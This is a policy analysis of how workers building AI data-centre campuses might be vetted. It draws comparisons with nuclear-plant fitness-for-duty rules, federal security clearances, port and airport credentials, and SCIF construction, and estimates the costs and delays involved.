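The escorts had to keep control of their workers and watch for unsafe acts and odd behaviour. They had to stop the job if they saw a condition that could harm a safety-related part, and contact security immediately about any other problem. They were in the fitness-for-duty programme themselves and had training in behavioural observation.

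The NRC also relied on escorts to check that workers did not show "characteristics of an insider threat", including hostile intent. An escort can see that someone has opened the wrong cabinet, but is unlikely to detect the intentions of a person they met that morning. The notice also sets no maximum number of workers per escort, although an escort who can watch two pipefitters closely could not do the same for 15.

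By November 2021 the reactors were nearly complete and their fresh fuel was already on site. The NRC next had to confirm that each reactor met the conditions of its licence before Southern Nuclear could load the fuel. This confirmation would also have brought the stricter security rules into force, even if loading was still weeks away and construction continued.

Southern Nuclear asked to postpone those rules until just before fuel loading. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc., Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (November 2021) postponed the requirements for access authorization and the full physical security system. The fuel stayed in a controlled area under the lighter rules for fresh fuel, and the full rules had to be in force before anyone moved it from there towards the reactor.

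A month later, the NRC did the same for fitness for duty. This seemed to conflict with the agency's 2008 statement that the full range of risks was possible once fuel had arrived on site, so a more rigorous programme had to be in place by then. In the December notice, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2021), the agency said this statement applied only after a plant had permission to load the fuel. It noted that the 2008 rules already let a new plant stay on subpart K while fuel was in storage, as long as the plant did not yet have that permission.

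The reading is defensible, and the practical effect was small. At Vogtle 3, about ten weeks passed between the NRC's confirmation and the start of fuel loading, in the late summer and autumn of 2022. Neither exemption relaxed subpart K itself or the stricter rules for inspectors and supervisors. All three exemptions nevertheless loosened requirements, and each time the company argued that vetting would slow or burden construction. The owner of a late and expensive data centre could make the same argument, with no regulator to judge it.

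### From exemption to general rule

In June 2026, the NRC proposed making these arrangements available to every new reactor, in the same package that would loosen the access checks. The full fitness-for-duty programme would start before the first fuel goes into the reactor, rather than when fuel arrives. Any site could escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in a subpart K programme, as long as it had written procedures and its escorts belonged to the stricter programme.

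The NRC bases both changes on the experience at Vogtle, but its explanation includes no results from there, such as how many people worked under escort, how often escorts stopped a job or whether anything went wrong. In that explanation, the NRC describes escorting as useful for people who may be on site only briefly, but doesn't mention Vogtle's limit of 30 days in 60. Without some limit, a site could keep a worker under escort for months and never test them.

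The proposal would also halve the random testing rate for most plant employees, from 50% to 25% a year. The rate would stay at 50% for reactor operators, security staff, the people who run the testing programme and supervisors of safety or security work. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it would also stay at 50% for contractors and vendors. Moltzen reports that the change would eliminate an estimated 12,600 tests a year, equal to about 44% of the 28,575 random tests that plant employees took in 2021.

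The NRC justifies the cut with about 35 years of results in which employees failed tests much less often than contractors' workers. New York State objected that the agency had not provided a substantive analysis, and the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the main electricians' union, also criticised the changes. At the 2021 failure rate of 0.28%, 12,600 tests would have found roughly 35 people. That is few for an industry of this size, but it leaves out anyone who would start using drugs because a test had become less likely. NRC figures also show that the failure rate among employees doubled from 0.14% in 2017 to 0.28% in 2021, though this only returned it to its 1990 level.

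The present rule applies the 50% testing rate to a site's whole programme, so a site can test contractors' workers at a lower rate and still comply if it tests enough of its own employees. *Performance Monitoring Program* (Condon, Mirick and colleagues, 2022), an analysis by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the NRC, found that sites often tested contractors' workers at rates between 30% and 49%, although these workers were more likely to fail than the sites' own employees. If the final rule sets 50% as a separate minimum for contractors, sites could no longer test them at these lower rates.

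The proposal would also make cheating harder by allowing sites to test saliva instead of urine on every occasion. At present, they may do so only when they already have grounds to watch the worker give the sample. A collector can watch a saliva test without invading the worker's privacy, so it is much harder for the worker to substitute another sample.

Plants would also stop auditing the outside laboratories that analyse the samples, because a federal programme already inspects them twice a year. Plants would still send the laboratories disguised samples with known contents. According to the NRC, these samples reveal unsatisfactory work every year, including positive samples reported as negative. Workers would repeat their fitness-for-duty training every two years instead of every year.

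The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Almost all of the savings would go to the industry. The estimate also covers physical security, cybersecurity and the storage of spent fuel, so it doesn't show how much escorts or fewer tests would save.

The security package still appears to be pending, though the NRC has been finishing other rules under the same presidential order. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) describes the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations, which came in October and concerned test data in licence applications. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) covers another change, in November, that narrows the work of a safety committee. Until the NRC finishes the security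 package, the 50% rate and the earlier deadline for the full programme still apply, and a new construction project that wants to use escorts needs its own exemption.

### Who cheats

Nuclear sites must report their test results to the NRC every year. Federal regulations require the reports to separate employees from contractors' workers and to count attempts to cheat. There seem to be no comparable public figures for data centre construction, or for American construction in general.

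Condon and colleagues used these reports to compare how often the two groups were known to have tried to cheat on tests from 2016 to 2019. The rules define such a "subversion attempt" as any deliberate act to avoid a test or make its result inaccurate. Contractors' workers made 869 known attempts in 283,284 pre-access tests, or about one in 330. Plant employees and applicants for their jobs made 13 in 33,061, or about one in 2,500.

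The difference was wider in random tests. Contractors' workers made 220 attempts in 92,021 tests and employees made 11 in 137,710, so the contractors' rate was about 30 times as high. The rate was highest in tests for cause, where a supervisor has already noticed something and the worker has the most to lose. In those tests it was 2.4% for contractors' workers and 0.8% for employees.

Contractors' workers made 1,181 of the 1,215 known attempts across all testing occasions in four years. Employment status alone may not explain this. A travelling worker takes a new pre-access test at one plant after another and may lose several weeks' pay by failing, while a permanent employee may have taken only one such test in years. The two groups also do different jobs. General maintenance, which includes much of the ordinary trade work, accounted for 832 attempts.

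Construction sites stood out even among contractors. During these years the industry was building new reactors at only two sites, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where the owners abandoned construction in 2017. The table shows attempts by contractors' workers.

| Site | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3 (construction) | 110 | 68 | – | – |
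| Vogtle 3 and 4 (construction) | 90 | 102 | 143 | 171 |
| All other sites, about 70 | 99 | 128 | 142 | 128 |
| Total | 299 | 298 | 285 | 299 |

In 2016 the two construction sites produced 200 of the 299 attempts. In 2019 Vogtle alone produced 171 of 299.

These are counts, and a site with more workers will have more cheats, but Vogtle's rate of attempts per test was probably still well above the average for contractors. Condon and colleagues do not give the number of tests at each site. Across the industry, contractors' workers took about 99,000 tests a year. For Vogtle's share of the attempts in 2019 to match its share of the tests, its workers would have had to take about 57,000 tests that year. That is far more than a workforce that peaked at just over 9,000 is likely to have taken, even with high turnover.

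Vogtle may also have been better at catching people. A site that reports no attempts may have honest workers or poor detection, and the figures don't show which. Condon and colleagues make this point, and note that some sites reported attempts year after year while others reported few or none.

The results for supervisors are more worrying for any site that plans to rely on escorts and foremen to watch workers. Excluding pre-access tests, contractors' supervisors committed 39 violations across the industry in four years, 26 of them at Vogtle's construction site. Eleven of those 26 were attempts to cheat on a test. The numbers are small, but sites depend on supervisors to notice and report impairment in everyone else.

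Condon and colleagues also say that people in higher-risk jobs made about 26% of all attempts. That is 313 people, but the reports list 224 of them only under "other", which could cover almost any job. The named categories with a clear link to safety or security, such as guards, supervisors and safety-related maintenance, account for 89 attempts, or 7% of all attempts. No licensed reactor operator was among them.

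Newer figures suggest little change. The NRC's presentation lists 288 attempts to cheat on drug tests in 2020 and 273 in 2021. Contractors' workers made about 95% of these attempts. For 2025, Moltzen reports 1,174 failed tests, the most in five years, and 293 people caught cheating. The NRC's count was higher in every year from 2016 to 2019, peaking at 307, although Moltzen calls 293 a record.

### Reliability and intent

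When the NRC introduced the programme in 1989, it argued that a worker who uses illegal drugs has shown disregard for rules and may not follow a nuclear plant's procedures carefully. This argument is weaker for marijuana, which many states now allow adults to use. Marijuana accounted for about half of the substances and refusals recorded for contractors' workers in 2021. A urine test can detect it days or weeks after use, long after any impairment has passed, so a positive result may come from a careful electrician who smoked at home the previous weekend.

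Cheating on a drug test is better evidence, because the person has deceived the site about something that affects their access. Condon and colleagues call it conclusive proof that someone cannot be trusted with unescorted access. That goes too far if it means the person is untrustworthy in every respect. The most likely motive is to get or keep a job, and someone who lies for that reason may not want to damage the plant or steal from it. Still, an employer has good reason to doubt that this person would report their own mistake on a safety-related part.

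Neither result measures hostile intent. The published figures do not link failed tests to theft, sabotage or espionage, and the link is probably weak for the most dangerous insiders, because a foreign intelligence service would prefer to place someone who could pass a drug test in a plant or data centre. The tests may help indirectly with less careful insiders, since an expensive addiction can make someone easier to bribe or blackmail, but no one appears to have measured how often this happens.

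If the example campus tested all 36,000 workers before admitting them, about 450 would fail at the 2021 rate for nuclear contractors' workers. At the 2016–2019 rate, the campus would catch about 110 people trying to cheat. Both numbers could be higher, because people who expect to fail may avoid nuclear work. Turning away people who fail or cheat would probably make the site safer for others working on live equipment.

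## Could the government vet this many workers?

A private company can arrange drug tests and call former employers, but it can't search intelligence files for a worker's ties to a foreign government. This is one reason the SL5 Task Force, in its draft standard, expects AI companies to need government help. The US government already investigates hundreds of thousands of people a year for jobs that require security clearances and for similar positions. But clearances are for people who will handle state secrets, which most workers on an AI megasite will never do.

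### What a clearance involves

The government labels information Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance at its level and a work-related reason to read it.

Suppose the electrician from the Texas campus applies for a Secret clearance. The first step is to fill out a form of more than 100 pages, which asks for about ten years of addresses and jobs and for details of foreign relatives, debts, arrests and drug use. Someone who has followed construction work around the country may have 20 addresses to remember. The government sends back incomplete applications. It rejected 2.9% of cases in the spring of 2026, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance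 Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting.

The investigation for a Secret clearance is mostly a search of records, including FBI fingerprint files, police and credit records, and the government's security files. An investigator normally interviews the applicant only if something needs explaining. For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator interviews every applicant and also talks to people who know them, such as colleagues, neighbours and former spouses.

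In the next stage, called adjudication, an official decides whether the person is eligible, using 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and criminal conduct. There is no pass mark. Years of good behaviour can outweigh an old conviction, but the official must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

People who pass go into continuous vetting, so a new arrest or a large debt can trigger an alert between jobs as well as during them. At the end of June 2026 the government stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations in nearly all cases.

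### Why most site workers can't apply

An employer has to put the electrician forward for a clearance, and the employer needs a clearance of its own, called a facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor that wants to give the employer classified work must sponsor it for that clearance. If a staffing agency employs the electrician, that staffing agency would need the facility clearance.

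One advantage of this requirement over commercial screening is that the government examines who owns and controls a firm before clearing it, which hurried data centre owners often fail to do. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the part of the defence department that runs most federal vetting, aims to finish 90% of these company reviews within 14 days. This is a target from its strategic plan for fiscal 2026 to 2028 and doesn't describe current performance (DCSA, 2026).

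The worker must also need to see classified information. Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order that governs clearances, bars agencies from granting a clearance solely to let someone enter or move around a controlled area if the site can reasonably keep classified information away from them. An electrician hanging cable trays in an empty hall closely fits that description. Cleared companies must request only the clearances they need, so a contractor can't request them for a reserve of 500 electricians in case a campus has work for them later.

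Finally, only US citizens can hold security clearances. Noncitizens with rare expertise can occasionally receive limited access, up to the Secret level, but other noncitizens don't qualify, even if they are permanent residents. This would exclude the many immigrants in American construction who have not become citizens.

Some workers on AI campuses could qualify for security clearances. At a March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security, officials described a service that lets small defence firms and universities do secret and top-secret work on a provider's computers (NISPPAC, 2026). A provider that hosts such work has a reason to clear the technicians who run those machines, but not the construction workers who poured the foundations.

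Applications that depend on a sponsor can also stop suddenly. During the 2025 government shutdown, DCSA's *NISP Notification* told contractors that, from 3 November, new requests required a government office to name each person and confirm that they were needed for work exempt from the shutdown. An AI company with a purely commercial campus would have had no government office to ask for that confirmation.

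To clear site workers in general, the government would therefore have to change the rules or create another kind of approval.

### How long the government takes

The number of pending investigations at DCSA reached 291,200 in September 2024 and fell to 222,700 by April 2025, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. It was 100,696 at the end of March 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's report for the second quarter of fiscal 2026. The council's chart shows about 259,000 for September 2024, so the two sources probably don't count the same cases, but the drop is more than 60% from either starting figure.

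The number of pending cases then rose again. The council's main report for the third quarter, April to June 2026, charts about 121,000. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), for the same quarter, puts the number at over 152,000. Follow-up investigations of continuous vetting alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter, and could explain most of the difference if the higher figure includes them and the lower one doesn't. The council attributes the growth in pending cases to these alerts and to a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

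The published waiting times look contradictory too, because they measure different things.

| What the figure covers | Period | Secret | Top Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | January–March 2026 | 44 days | 57 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Investigation only, all cases | April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days | Performance Accountability Council |
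| Whole process, all of government, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days | Jones |
| Whole process, industry, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole process, industry, all cases | April–June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | ClearanceJobs |

The lowest numbers cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Congress set that method in 2004, and the council has now begun including every case. It has also restated the 44 and 57 days as 51 and 90. The first pair was for the end of the quarter, so the second may be an average over all three months.

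Industry's numbers are higher because they cover the time from application to decision, and deciding an industry case takes longer than investigating it. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, breaks down the 197 days for a Secret clearance into 21 to start the case, 59 to investigate it and 117 to adjudicate it. It warns against comparing the total with its own earlier figure of 156 days, which left out the slowest cases. Industry representatives asked DCSA in March why adjudication was taking longer.

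Contractors' workers, who would include construction workers, appear to wait longer than other applicants even on the same measure. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post by Jones on a job board's blog, gives a government-wide average of 92 days for Secret cases in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 156 for industry. The council first published 104 days for that quarter and later changed the figure without explanation.

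About 80% of people start work before the final decision, on a preliminary determination based on the form, fingerprints and the most informative record checks. In the spring of 2026, the preliminary determination took about 11 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret clearances, and 24 days for high-risk ones, which include Top Secret. These averages cover only the agencies that report them, and a worker would still have to be eligible and have a sponsor. But an 11-day wait is close to workable for a construction schedule. At Hinkley Point C, workers left for other jobs when clearance took more than six weeks. An industry applicant would wait 28 weeks for a final Secret decision.

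### Unreliable data and a late computer system

The reported waiting times may be wrong. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that more than 60% of the fiscal 2024 clearance data GAO reviewed were inaccurate or incomplete. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses these data to oversee the process. *What DCSA Actually Does*, another recruitment blog post, cites GAO as finding that 86% of agencies' timeliness data were inaccurate and a third were off by more than 20%. For a 197-day wait, a 20% error is nearly six weeks.

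The National Background Investigation Services, a new computer system, was supposed to make vetting faster and the records better. The defence department began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. The department missed that date and several later ones, paused the work in 2024 to replan, and now aims to finish by the end of September 2027. DCSA also plans to retire the old case-processing system by then. The department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors up to 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

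GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The programme has not identified its critical path or formally analysed the risk of further delays. It has also postponed at least 46% of the related milestones since April 2025. Relying on this system to be ready to vet AI workers in 2027 would be a considerable risk.

The system followed two breaches in 2015 that exposed the vetting files and other sensitive records of more than 22 million federal employees and contractors. Keeping files on AI site workers in one place would create a similar risk. A foreign intelligence service that stole them could use them to find server technicians with large debts or relatives abroad.

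AI may speed up vetting before the new system is complete. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA was using AI to make many small decisions and then pass them to a human. Under DCSA's plan, people remain responsible for every final judgement. Agencies can already automate the adjudication of cases with little or no adverse information, which lets qualifying people in some positions start work more than 20 days sooner. These measures had not yet brought industry's average time below six months.

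### Three campuses

If three example campuses submitted every worker for vetting, the government would have to vet 108,000 people. That is more than the number of cases DCSA had pending at the end of March 2026, but fewer than it had pending three months later.

The comparison is misleading because pending cases are counted at one moment, while hiring is counted over a period. DCSA could have 100,000 cases open and still finish several times that many in a year. Its yearly volume is a better comparison. In the 12 months to March 2026, that was about 399,000 initial investigations at the Secret level and 142,000 at the Top Secret level, or 541,000 together. GAO's figure of around 2 million investigations a year includes simpler kinds of check.

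| New demand | People a year | Share of 541,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 permanent staff at each of three campuses, hired over three years | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Every worker at three example campuses, over three years | 36,000 | 7% |
| The same 108,000 people in a single year | 108,000 | 20% |
| Every worker at ten example campuses, over three years | 120,000 | 22% |

Clearing the permanent staff would barely register. Clearing every builder at three campuses would be a noticeable but manageable increase, if DCSA hired enough investigators and adjudicators to match. The number of extra cases open at any time would then be:

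pending cases = new cases per day × average days per case

At 36,000 cases a year, about 99 would arrive each day. If each investigation took 57 days, about 5,600 would be open at once. As a check, the same calculation with DCSA's existing volume and times gives about 94,000 open investigations, fairly close to the number it reports. If the whole process took 197 days, about 19,400 workers would be waiting for a decision at any time, more than twice the peak workforce of one example campus.

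If DCSA did not expand, and its present staff could only just keep up with present demand, the extra cases would add 108,000 to the backlog over three years, roughly doubling it from its March 2026 level. Everyone else who needed a clearance, including soldiers and engineers at defence companies, would also wait longer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Backlog of Security Clearance Investigations Declines* recorded a rise in the backlog from about 190,000 cases in August 2014 to more than 710,000 in February 2018. The government had stopped using the private firm that did much of its fieldwork, and replacing those investigators took years. Vetting for AI sites could face the same problem, because investigative capacity is easier to lose than to rebuild.

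The wait for a clearance is a bigger obstacle than the number of workers. Workers at the example campus average 1,500 hours each, about nine months of full-time work. Many would have finished most of their work before a Secret clearance arrived, and a specialist hired for six weeks would not receive one in time.

Vetting would also continue after the worker left. Industry already has about 984,000 enrolments in continuous vetting, and 108,000 more would be an increase of 11%. According to GAO, the number of alerts that officials must review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in mid-2025. A large part of a construction workforce changes employers or is difficult to reach, and DCSA has told industry that alerts about such people are hard to resolve.

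One government office can accept a worker's clearance from another, but the data centre industry has no such system. Within the defence department, accepting a person whom another office has already vetted takes up to two days on average. An electrician who moved between two cleared projects there would not have to start the vetting again.

### The port workers' card

The government also vets many tradespeople without giving them security clearances. People who need unescorted access to secure areas of ports and ships carry a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a card that stores their fingerprints. About 2.3 million people held one in December 2025, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026). The card lasts five years, so maintaining that many requires about 460,000 new assessments or renewals a year. The three example campuses would add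 about 8% to that yearly number.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the checks. Applicants provide fingerprints and proof of identity and immigration status, and pay a fee that has been about $125 in recent years. The TSA searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, and keeps checking them while the card is valid. Permanent residents and some other non-citizens can apply for the card, though not for a clearance. The TSA does not interview applicants' neighbours or former employers.

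The list of disqualifying offences is public, so workers can check it before they apply. Espionage, treason, terrorism and murder are among the offences that disqualify an applicant for life. Others, including robbery, arson, bribery, smuggling and drug dealing, disqualify an applicant for seven years after conviction or five years after release from prison. A rejected applicant can appeal or, for many offences, ask for a waiver.

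The list was written to prevent attacks on the transport system, and it leaves out ordinary theft and burglary. The electrician with an eight-year-old theft conviction would probably receive the card. Theft is the best-documented crime at data centre sites, so an AI scheme that borrowed the list unchanged would address the fear of sabotage better than the losses owners have actually suffered.

Many pipefitters and electricians on the Gulf Coast already have a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) because they work at refineries and chemical terminals. A campus in Texas or Louisiana could treat the card as useful evidence when vetting them, and a free TSA app lets anyone scan a card to see whether the agency has cancelled it. But the card is meant for people who need access to ports, so an electrician who works only inland generally has no grounds to apply.

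Audits of the scheme have found problems at every stage. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *TWIC Background Checks are Not as Reliable as They Could Be* (2016), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the TSA used no fraud-detection techniques in the background check, had weak quality control, and could grant cards despite "questionable circumstances".

GAO's audit ten years later mainly covered the ports. Between fiscal 2019 and 2024, Coast Guard inspectors at about 3,400 facilities recorded 888 lesser failures to follow the card rules and 83 violations, which are more serious. Many of the violations involved people without cards entering secure areas unescorted. They made up 38% of all violations recorded in facility inspections, although card rules are only 5% of the inspectors' checklist.

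Continuous vetting achieves little if guards at the gate don't learn which cards have been cancelled. The TSA publishes a list of cancelled cards every day, but only cruise terminals have to use the electronic readers that check it automatically. Elsewhere, guards can check the list by hand but often don't. Port officials told GAO about a worker who used his father's card when his own was on the list. In May 2026, even the Coast Guard was inspecting cards by eye because it had no readers that worked with the list.

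### Airport badges

At airports, by contrast, the airport operator issues the badge and arranges a fingerprint-based criminal records check, while the TSA carries out a threat assessment. A worker must pass both before entering restricted areas alone. An AI megasite might have a similar arrangement, with a government agency doing the searches and the owner running the badge office.

The airport list of offences is stricter about property crime than the port list. It covers felony theft, burglary and possession of stolen goods within the past ten years. If the electrician's eight-year-old theft conviction was for a felony, it would prevent unescorted work at an airport but not work at a port.

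In November 2026 the inspector general reported that some airports had issued badges before the TSA finished its assessments. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, put the number of airports at about 20. In one case described in Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026), the TSA told an airport not to give a worker a badge, but the airport had already issued one and left it active for more than five months afterwards. The badge worked for 177 days in all. The TSA could not confirm that the worker had permission to work in the United States, and the auditors did not find that the worker had committed any crime.

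The auditors examined 4,658 inspection records from fiscal 2021 to 2024. They found that the TSA did not consistently return to confirm that airports had corrected such mistakes, some of which lasted up to 1,082 days. No airport received a fine. The usual response was a warning, counselling or no action.

Data errors made the problem worse. In a sample of 457 applicants' records from five airports, the auditors found cases where the airport and the TSA had recorded different levels of access for the same person. A 2011 audit posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats had already found missing or inaccurate birthdates, birthplaces and assessment results in data from 359 airport badge offices.

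Even with accurate records, an agency can miss people if it can't see all the relevant files. The Week's *At least 73 airline workers should have been disqualified by the TSA* covered a 2015 audit that found 73 aviation workers with terrorism-related codes in government files. The TSA had approved them because the policy on sharing watchlists did not give it access to every category. An agency that vetted workers at AI megasites would similarly need access to counterintelligence records, or it would add little to what a good commercial screening company can do.

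### Chemical plants and New York's building sites

The federal programme for chemical plants was in some ways the closest match for AI megasites, because it covered private industrial sites far from any port or airport. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, about 3,200 plants with dangerous chemicals had to protect themselves against attack. They had to check the identity, criminal history and right to work of employees, contractors' workers and unescorted visitors who could reach restricted areas. The plants arranged these three checks themselves, usually through commercial firms, and decided which offences were disqualifying.

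The government did the fourth check, comparing names with its terrorist watchlist. A plant could submit a worker's details or, in many cases, rely on a card such as the TWIC, whose holders had already been checked. The plant might never learn of a match. To protect a case, investigators sometimes watch a suspect without alerting the employer, which leaves the site's manager unable to act.

Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023 and appears not to have revived it. The government estimated that plants had been submitting about 9,000 names a month, or about 108,000 a year, which equals the whole workforce of the three example campuses. Checking that many names against one list is therefore feasible. The check is narrow, though, because an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service has no reason to be on a terrorist watchlist.

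New York has a vetting scheme designed for construction workers. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owns the region's main airports, several bridges and the World Trade Center site, requires many contractors' workers to join the Secure Worker Access Consortium. The consortium checks their identity and criminal history and issues a card. The card belongs to the worker, who can keep using it after moving to another contractor on a Port Authority project.

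Under its contracts, the Port Authority has also reimbursed contractors for the fees of workers who pass, but not of those who fail. This gives contractors a reason to check their workers before sending them. However, the consortium has no special access to intelligence files, so it helps more with the loss of information between contractors than with the threat from foreign governments.

A group of data centre owners could copy the consortium without waiting for Congress, but they would need a law to add the FBI and watchlist searches, as the nuclear plants did.

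### Building secret rooms with uncleared crews

The government often uses workers without clearances to build places that will hold its most sensitive secrets. Its intelligence agencies keep such material in specially protected rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). A SCIF holds no secrets while it is being built, so the main danger during construction is that somebody will hide a device in it or leave a weakness in its walls.

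The agency approves a construction security plan before work starts, and a site security manager controls entry to the work area. In the United States the crews are usually citizens or permanent residents, though the official who will approve the room can allow others with extra precautions. Where the risk justifies it, the agency assigns construction surveillance technicians, who are cleared Americans with enough knowledge of building to notice a cable that isn't in the drawings. They watch the crew and inspect materials. Some projects also buy materials at random from ordinary stock so that no supplier knows where a particular item will go. Specialists inspect the finished room before anyone brings in classified material.

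The method would work well for parts of an AI megasite, such as the rooms that will contain network equipment and the controls for power and cooling. An owner could apply it there while ordinary crews build the rest. Extending it to the whole site would be much harder. A SCIF may be a few offices on one floor, with perhaps a dozen people for its surveillance technicians to watch, while a campus has up to 9,000 workers in long server halls that change every day.

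Nuclear weapons sites have to manage construction around secrets that are already there. The Department of Energy has its own clearances, known as Q and L, for people who need access to nuclear weapons information or certain nuclear materials. One way it limits the number of cleared builders is by shrinking the most heavily guarded area. It has worked to do this at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes enriched uranium, so that demolition and construction on the land outside can proceed under lighter rules. An AI company could similarly fence off each finished hall, but only if it had planned separate entrances, cable routes and cooling pipes from the start.

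Strict rules at these sites do not guarantee that the badge office follows them. Auditors for the Department of Energy found that the operator of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina generally met the badge requirements. The one exception was that some employees received a local site badge after signing a promise to go straight to the medical office for a drug test. If they didn't turn up, the medical staff did not have to tell the security staff, and the security staff did not check. The airports and the ports had similar trouble passing results from one office to another.

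### The embassy in Moscow

The best-known failure of construction security happened at the new US embassy in Moscow. The United States had agreed to let Soviet workers build the main structure, and they began in 1979. Soviet plants cast many of the concrete columns and beams off-site, where no American could watch. In 1985 the United States stopped the work after inspectors found listening devices in the structure.

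Background checks on the site's workers would not have prevented the tampering, because the Soviet government controlled the workforce and much of the tampering took place in factories before the parts arrived. No American campus depends on a hostile government for its builders, but data centres do use factory-made electrical rooms and cooling units, assembled by people who never enter the campus. An owner that vets only the workers on site would leave those units exposed to the same kind of factory tampering.

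The devices were extremely difficult to remove because they were part of the building. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador what he said were the plans for them. The Americans could not be sure the plans were complete, and for years officials and Congress argued about whether to demolish the whole building.

In the end, American crews with clearances rebuilt only part of the embassy. They removed the top two floors and put up four new ones, using materials shipped from the United States under guard. The embassy opened in 2000, with classified work on the new floors and ordinary business on the old ones.

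## What would vetting cost, and would enough workers remain?

The embassy in Moscow needed cleared crews for only four floors, but the owner of the example campus would have to vet 36,000 people. It would pay in fees, in time lost while workers wait, and in the search for replacements when it turns someone away. As a formula:

cost = *N* × (*F* + *D* × *W*) + *R* × *C*

*N* is the number of people to vet, *F* the fee per person, *D* the number of working days each person waits, and *W* the cost of a day's waiting. *R* is the number of people the site rejects, and *C* is the cost of replacing one of them.

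### Three depths of checking

These calculations assume that each day of waiting costs $400, or eight hours at $50 an hour. North Highland used about the same rate to value the time of temporary workers at a nuclear operator that processed more than 15,000 of them a year. The rate is also plausible for electricians, whose median wage is $30.38 an hour according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, because employers pay payroll taxes, insurance and overheads on top of wages.

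We assume a commercial check costs $100, including searches of county records and a urine test. This is a guess, because screening companies seldom publish what they charge large customers. We also assume a wait of two working days, the middle of the range Verified Credentials gives.

No price for a complete nuclear investigation seems to be public either, but its parts add up to about $800: the $100 above, the NRC's $32 fingerprint fee, $12 for a credit report at DCSA's (2025) rate for fiscal 2027, an assumed $150 for a psychological test, and an assumed ten hours of staff time to call employers and references and reach a decision. In-person interviews would cost far more, since DCSA charges $424 for each interview with someone who knows the applicant. The assumed wait is ten working days, a little longer than Rullion advertises for Hinkley Point C.

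A Secret clearance also costs about $800. DCSA charges defence agencies $735 to investigate and adjudicate a case, plus $71 for nine months of continuous vetting, which is how long the average worker spends on the campus. Some cases need extra work, such as inquiries abroad for $990 or an interview to resolve a question about the records for $1,056. DCSA is introducing a product that averages these extras into a single price of $1,120, which would add about $14 million for the whole campus. Industry waits an average of 197 days for a clearance, or about 135 working days.

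The defence department normally pays for its contractors' clearances, but an AI company without classified work could hardly expect the same. The federal rules in the eCFR offer a precedent for charging, since they require people who apply to the NRC for a clearance to pay DCSA's price plus a processing fee.

Finally, assume that the site rejects 5% of people after a commercial check and 10% after either deeper check. Replacing each rejected person costs $2,000, equal to a week of someone's time, plus another round of vetting.

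| | Commercial check | Nuclear-style check | Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per person | $100 | $800 | $800 |
| Working days of waiting | 2 | 10 | 135 |
| People rejected | 1,800 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Total if nobody gets paid to wait | $7 million | $39 million | $39 million |
| Total if everybody gets paid to wait | $38 million | $197 million | $2.2 billion |

The cost of the first two checks would probably fall between the two totals. Subcontractors can submit many names while the workers are still busy on another project, so the wait adds no cost, but when a crew has to be replaced over a weekend, somebody pays for the idle days while the checks are completed. In *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, Jones counts "a seat that cannot bill yet" among the costs of hiring people who need clearances.

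The $2.2 billion figure suggests that the scheme would not work. At $50 an hour, all the labour on the example campus costs $2.7 billion, and no owner would spend another $2.2 billion on people who were not working. Workers would take other jobs while they waited, and many would never arrive. If they could start on a preliminary determination, after about eight working days, the total including paid waiting would fall to roughly $166 million. That is slightly less than the nuclear-style check would cost, though workers would still need a sponsor and a reason to see classified information. Top Secret clearances would cost $225 million in fees alone.

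These sums are small compared with the cost of the campus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. For a one-gigawatt campus, the nuclear-style check with paid waiting would cost 0.4% of the total, or 1.4% of the $14 billion not spent on that hardware.

### What a day of delay costs

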